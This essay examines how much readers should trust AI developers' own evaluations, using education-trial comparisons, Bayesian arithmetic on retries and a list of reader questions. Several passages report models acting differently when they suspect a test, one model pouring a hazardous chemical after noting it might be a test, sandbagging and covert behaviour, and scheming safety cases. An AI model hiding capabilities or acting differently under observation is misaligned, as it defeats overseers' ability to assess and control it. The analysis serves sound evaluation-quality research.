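Changing who chooses and pays evaluators will take years, if it happens at all. Until then, readers of system cards have to decide how far to trust companies' tests of their own models. The education and AI cases suggest where to look, because interested parties influenced results, or could have, through the same five choices:

| Choice | Education | AI |
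|---|---|---|
| Which test | A vocabulary test that covers only the words the program taught | A proxy task and pass mark that the developer sets for itself |
| Which students or model version | Results for the 5% or so of students who used the software as recommended | A version of Llama 4 customized to win votes, which Meta did not offer for download |
| How much effort | Coaching that paying schools won't get | The tools, time and tokens that testers give the model |
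| When to stop | Calling a failed trial a pilot and running another | Testing 27 private variants |
| What to publish | Trials that the company never releases | Outside findings that need the developer's approval |

None of these requires anyone to falsify a number. In April 2026 the US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance.

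The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. OpenAI gave o3 virology questions with one correct answer each, and it scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains that the nonprofit SecureBio later tested both models with a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring established practice.

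Effort can change a score even more. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools. OpenAI's launch post gave the highest score at any level of effort. Reporting the highest score makes a product look better in a sales benchmark, but it would be the cautious choice in a test of dangerous capabilities, because criminals will also look for the best tools.

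Forlini also found that the post changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates, and some of the changes favored its rivals. But a company that can rerun a test and revise the result can also stop once it gets a result it likes.

### Where education is a poor guide

A weak safety test usually helps the AI developer because it can make a dangerous model look harmless, whereas a weak trial of learning software usually hurts the seller because it can miss a real benefit.

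Research on harmful products is a closer parallel to AI safety evaluations than research on education technology is. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites evidence that tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Reviews by soda-funded researchers were also much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity.

Independence is also a less reliable safeguard in AI, because an outside team may be worse at elicitation than the developer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. A university team with a basic account and simple prompts could therefore miss an ability that the developer's staff would find. Outsiders can also raise false alarms, and *Expanding External Access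 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access would reduce both these and missed dangers. For chemical and biological tests, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current results understate or overstate the risk.

AI results also go out of date faster. A good trial of a phonics program can be useful for a decade, but a developer may replace a model, or the software around it, within months, and the new version needs new evidence.

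Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI models control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion didn't always make the model careful. In one episode, it noted that refusing to pour a chemical might be the right behavior in a simulated test, then poured it anyway.

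At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Training can make it harder to spot when models recognize tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced models' covert behavior but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognizing the tests.

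Outsiders can test a reading program without the seller's help, but they usually need the developer's help to test an unreleased AI model. If a model is released for anyone to download, outsiders can then test it on their own. Even so, *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only eight of 40 technical reports on such models included a third-party evaluation, although outsiders may have published others elsewhere.

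### The developer effect that nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured a developer effect for AI safety evaluations. The ratio of 1.7 from school studies is not a substitute, because it describes exaggerated benefits rather than missed dangers.

Some researchers have compared developers' and outsiders' scores for the same model on the same test, but mainly on tests of general ability. The largest comparison is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a fellowship program for AI safety research. Across 194 matched pairs, developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap was about the same for American and Chinese companies.

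If a model's true score is 80%, an excess of 5 points is a ratio of only 85 / 80 = 1.06. The excess may also reflect different settings more than dishonesty, since developers often report a model's best performance. The estimate is fairly rough. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that only 15 benchmarks had enough data and that an audit of the methods found 27 problems. It also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0.

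Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores found a smaller gap. Seven of the eight developers it covered had published their own scores, which averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. The standard error of that difference is about 1.0, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Most public benchmark results can't be compared with another organization's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and only one party had reported results for 98.2% of them. In 52% of 181 sets of results from more than one organization, the results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The paper doesn't report whether the developers' scores were usually higher.

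Safety comparisons are even harder to find. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the developer's results with the agency's own, but Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

A study could measure the effect directly by having two teams test the same models:

1. The developer stores a copy of each model and gives an outside team the same access as its own staff.
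2. Both teams register their plans, then run the same dangerous-capability tests without seeing each other's results.
3. They first use identical settings, which would reveal errors and misreporting. They then use their own methods, which would reveal differences in effort.
4. They publish every result and average the gap between the outside team's scores and the developer's.

If the gaps had a standard deviation of 10 points, a study would need about (2.8 × 10 / 5)² ≈ 31 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 5 points. It would need more in practice, because results from one developer tend to resemble each other.

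A developer that knew about the comparison would probably test more carefully than usual, which would shrink the effect. The researchers could avoid this by also using scores the developer had published before the study began. They would also need to account for the outside team's skill, because if both teams missed an ability, their scores would match and both would be wrong. After testing separately, the teams could pool their methods to find the highest score they could get, then measure how far each had fallen short of it.

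### What one clean result is worth

Without a measured discount, a reader can still work out which facts matter most. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A test catches the capability 90% of the time, and gives a false alarm for 5% of models that lack it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are not. The test gives a clean result to:

- 10% of the dangerous models: 0.10 × 200 = 20
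- 95% of the others: 0.95 × 800 = 760

After one clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 20 / (20 + 760) = 2.6%. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, it clears 100 of them, and the chance rises to 100 / (100 + 760) = 11.6%.

Now suppose the developer may try up to three times and publish any clean result. With the better test, a dangerous model has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of at least one clean result, so about 54 of the 200 will get one. Nearly all of the 800 harmless models will too (1 − 0.05³ = 99.99%). The chance of danger after the published result is:

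54.2 / (54.2 + 799.9) = 6.3%

With the weaker test, 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the dangerous models get a clean result, which is 175 of them:

175 / (175 + 799.9) = 18%

| | One try | Up to three tries, any clean result published |
|---|---|---|
| Test catches 90% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Test catches 50% | 11.6% | 18% |

In the worst case, the published result lowers the chance only from 20% to 18%. Test quality also matters more here than the number of tries, so a reader should be less worried after the best of three results from the better test than after a single honest result from the weaker one.

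These figures assume that the tries are independent. If a model holds back whenever it recognizes the test, it may pass every time. In the extreme case where repeat tries always give the same result, the weaker test leaves the chance at 11.6% however often the developer runs it, whereas three independent clean results would lower it to 3.5%.

Many safety tests count harmful answers to a long list of prompts instead of giving a single verdict. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what it's worth to find none. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and it gives none in 520 prompts. That result is only slightly less likely from the worse model:

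(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

If the chance that it was the worse model was 20% before the test, it is still 16% afterward. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 clean prompts would lower the chance from 20% to 2.4%. A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore be good evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur works at a security company, which may benefit from demand for stricter tests, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

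Nobody knows the true inputs to these calculations for a real model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a formal attempt to weigh the evidence for Google DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't scheme against their developers. Two reviewers found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but the resulting numbers weren't directly useful. The likelihoods were highly subjective, and much of the evidence overlapped. Similarly, the 2.6% and 18% are useful mainly for comparing situations, not as estimates for any model.

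### Results that hurt the developer

A developer's bad news deserves more weight than its good news. In the same example, the better test raises an alarm for 180 of the dangerous models and 40 of the others, so after one alarm the chance of danger is 180 / 220 = 82%. Even with the weaker test, it is 100 / 140 = 71%. A weak test is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at ruling danger out. If the developer could have retried until it got a clean result but published the alarm instead, the alarm is even more convincing.

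This applies only if the finding is bad for the developer. Evidence that strangers can easily bypass a model's safeguards probably is, but a high score on a hacking test may not be.

Other funders also have preferences. CAISI is an American agency, and a finding that Chinese models lag behind suits its government. It therefore matters that CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, which stopped it from choosing them by their results. For the same reason, somewhat more weight should go to its finding that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable downloadable model when it was released.

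A charity that fears catastrophe from AI may prefer alarming results, and it could get them without interfering with anyone's work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes how companies can shape a field by funding scientists who already favor their views and then leaving them alone. A charity could do the same, even without meaning to.

### Questions for a reader

The following questions are for a reader who has just seen a clean result. They are in order of importance, starting with those whose answers could make the result worthless.

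1. What does the developer claim, and what result would have refuted it? If the developer didn't say in advance, it could have explained away almost any score.
2. Which version did the testers use? A test of dangerous capabilities needs a version without safeguards, while a test of safeguards needs the version and software that customers get. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), changing how the surrounding software divided up tasks lowered models' safety rates on one benchmark by anywhere from 1 to 38 percentage points.
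3. Would the test have caught the danger? Good signs are generous time and tools, scores that had stopped rising with more effort, and success in detecting the ability in a model known to have it.
4. Could the model have recognized the test, and did anyone check?
5. How many tests and attempts took place, and did the developer publish all of them?
6. Who could block or edit the findings?
7. Has anyone else repeated the test, or looked for the same danger in a different way?
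8. Who chose and paid the testers, and what result would each party have preferred?

Payment comes last because it affects how a reader should treat gaps in the earlier answers, not what a test can detect. A missing detail is probably an oversight if nobody involved had a stake in the result, but it deserves less benefit of the doubt if the developer ran the test.

Anthropic, for example, used its CoBench test to argue that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the company's researchers. Anthropic said what score would have counted against that claim, so the test does reasonably well on the first question. It does worse on the third, because short investigations may have lowered the model's score, and on the seventh, because it uses Anthropic's private code and messages, which outsiders can't easily get. The low score is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself, and a reader would want other evidence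 for the claim.

### Assurance levels and reporting standards

Several existing schemes cover parts of this list. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an outside audit can provide:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
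| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Careless practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection |

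In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the highest level of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing.

With an AAL-2 audit, the reader could answer several of their questions. AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. AAL-1 auditors do much less of this, so a clean AAL-1 result may be closer to the 50% test in the example than to the 90% test.

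The requirements for payment are looser. Brundage and colleagues don't require the money to come from someone other than the audited company until AAL-3. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the company may have released a new model by the end. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change.

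The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about its tests of a model's chemical and biological skills. They include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the results that would have falsified the conclusion. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an outside organization and include that organization's statement in the report.

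STREAM grades only the report, so a developer could get full marks for describing a weak test in detail, though readers could then see that it was weak. The checklist also has no item for tests that the developer ran but left out of the report.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on three leading models from spring 2025, chosen because the reports were among the most detailed available. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions. In a later study of AI tests in general, Reuel and colleagues examined 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported. Developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders supplied 17% of them on average.

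STREAM and the assurance levels leave the reader to combine the quality of the evidence with what it found. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for AI agents, gives two separate grades, much as the What Works Clearinghouse does. The first, from 0 to 3, rates how well the agent does something, such as blocking unsafe actions, and the second rates the evidence for that. A strong safeguard that the developer has described but nobody has tested would get a 3 with a low grade for evidence.

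The AI field still has no agreed ranking of evidence. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) makes this complaint and proposes a ranking that places evidence higher when it comes from more realistic settings and covers a longer period.

### Whether one clean test should be enough

ESSA can put a program in its top tier on the strength of one positive study. The equivalent rule for AI would be to certify a model after one clean evaluation, and it would be much easier to abuse:

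| | Chance of an undeserved pass in one try | In at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Useless reading program | 2.5% | 7% |
| Dangerous model, test catches 90% | 10% | 27% |
| Dangerous model, test catches 50% | 50% | 88% |

Requiring statistical significance gives education some protection, because a small or careless trial usually finds nothing and earns no rating. In a safety evaluation, finding no danger is the favorable result, so a similar tier would reward careless tests unless it set a minimum for how reliably they detect danger. Rules about study design, which the ESSA tiers rely on heavily, wouldn't be enough.

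The assurance levels avoid the worst of this because they grade an audit's depth rather than certify a model for passing a single test. But a company could still hire several auditors and publish only the most positive report. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors.

Customers may also mistake an AAL-2 label for a good result. An auditor could find and report serious problems in an AAL-2 audit, and the company could still advertise that its model had undergone one, much as the seller of the fictional reading program could advertise its inconclusive trial.
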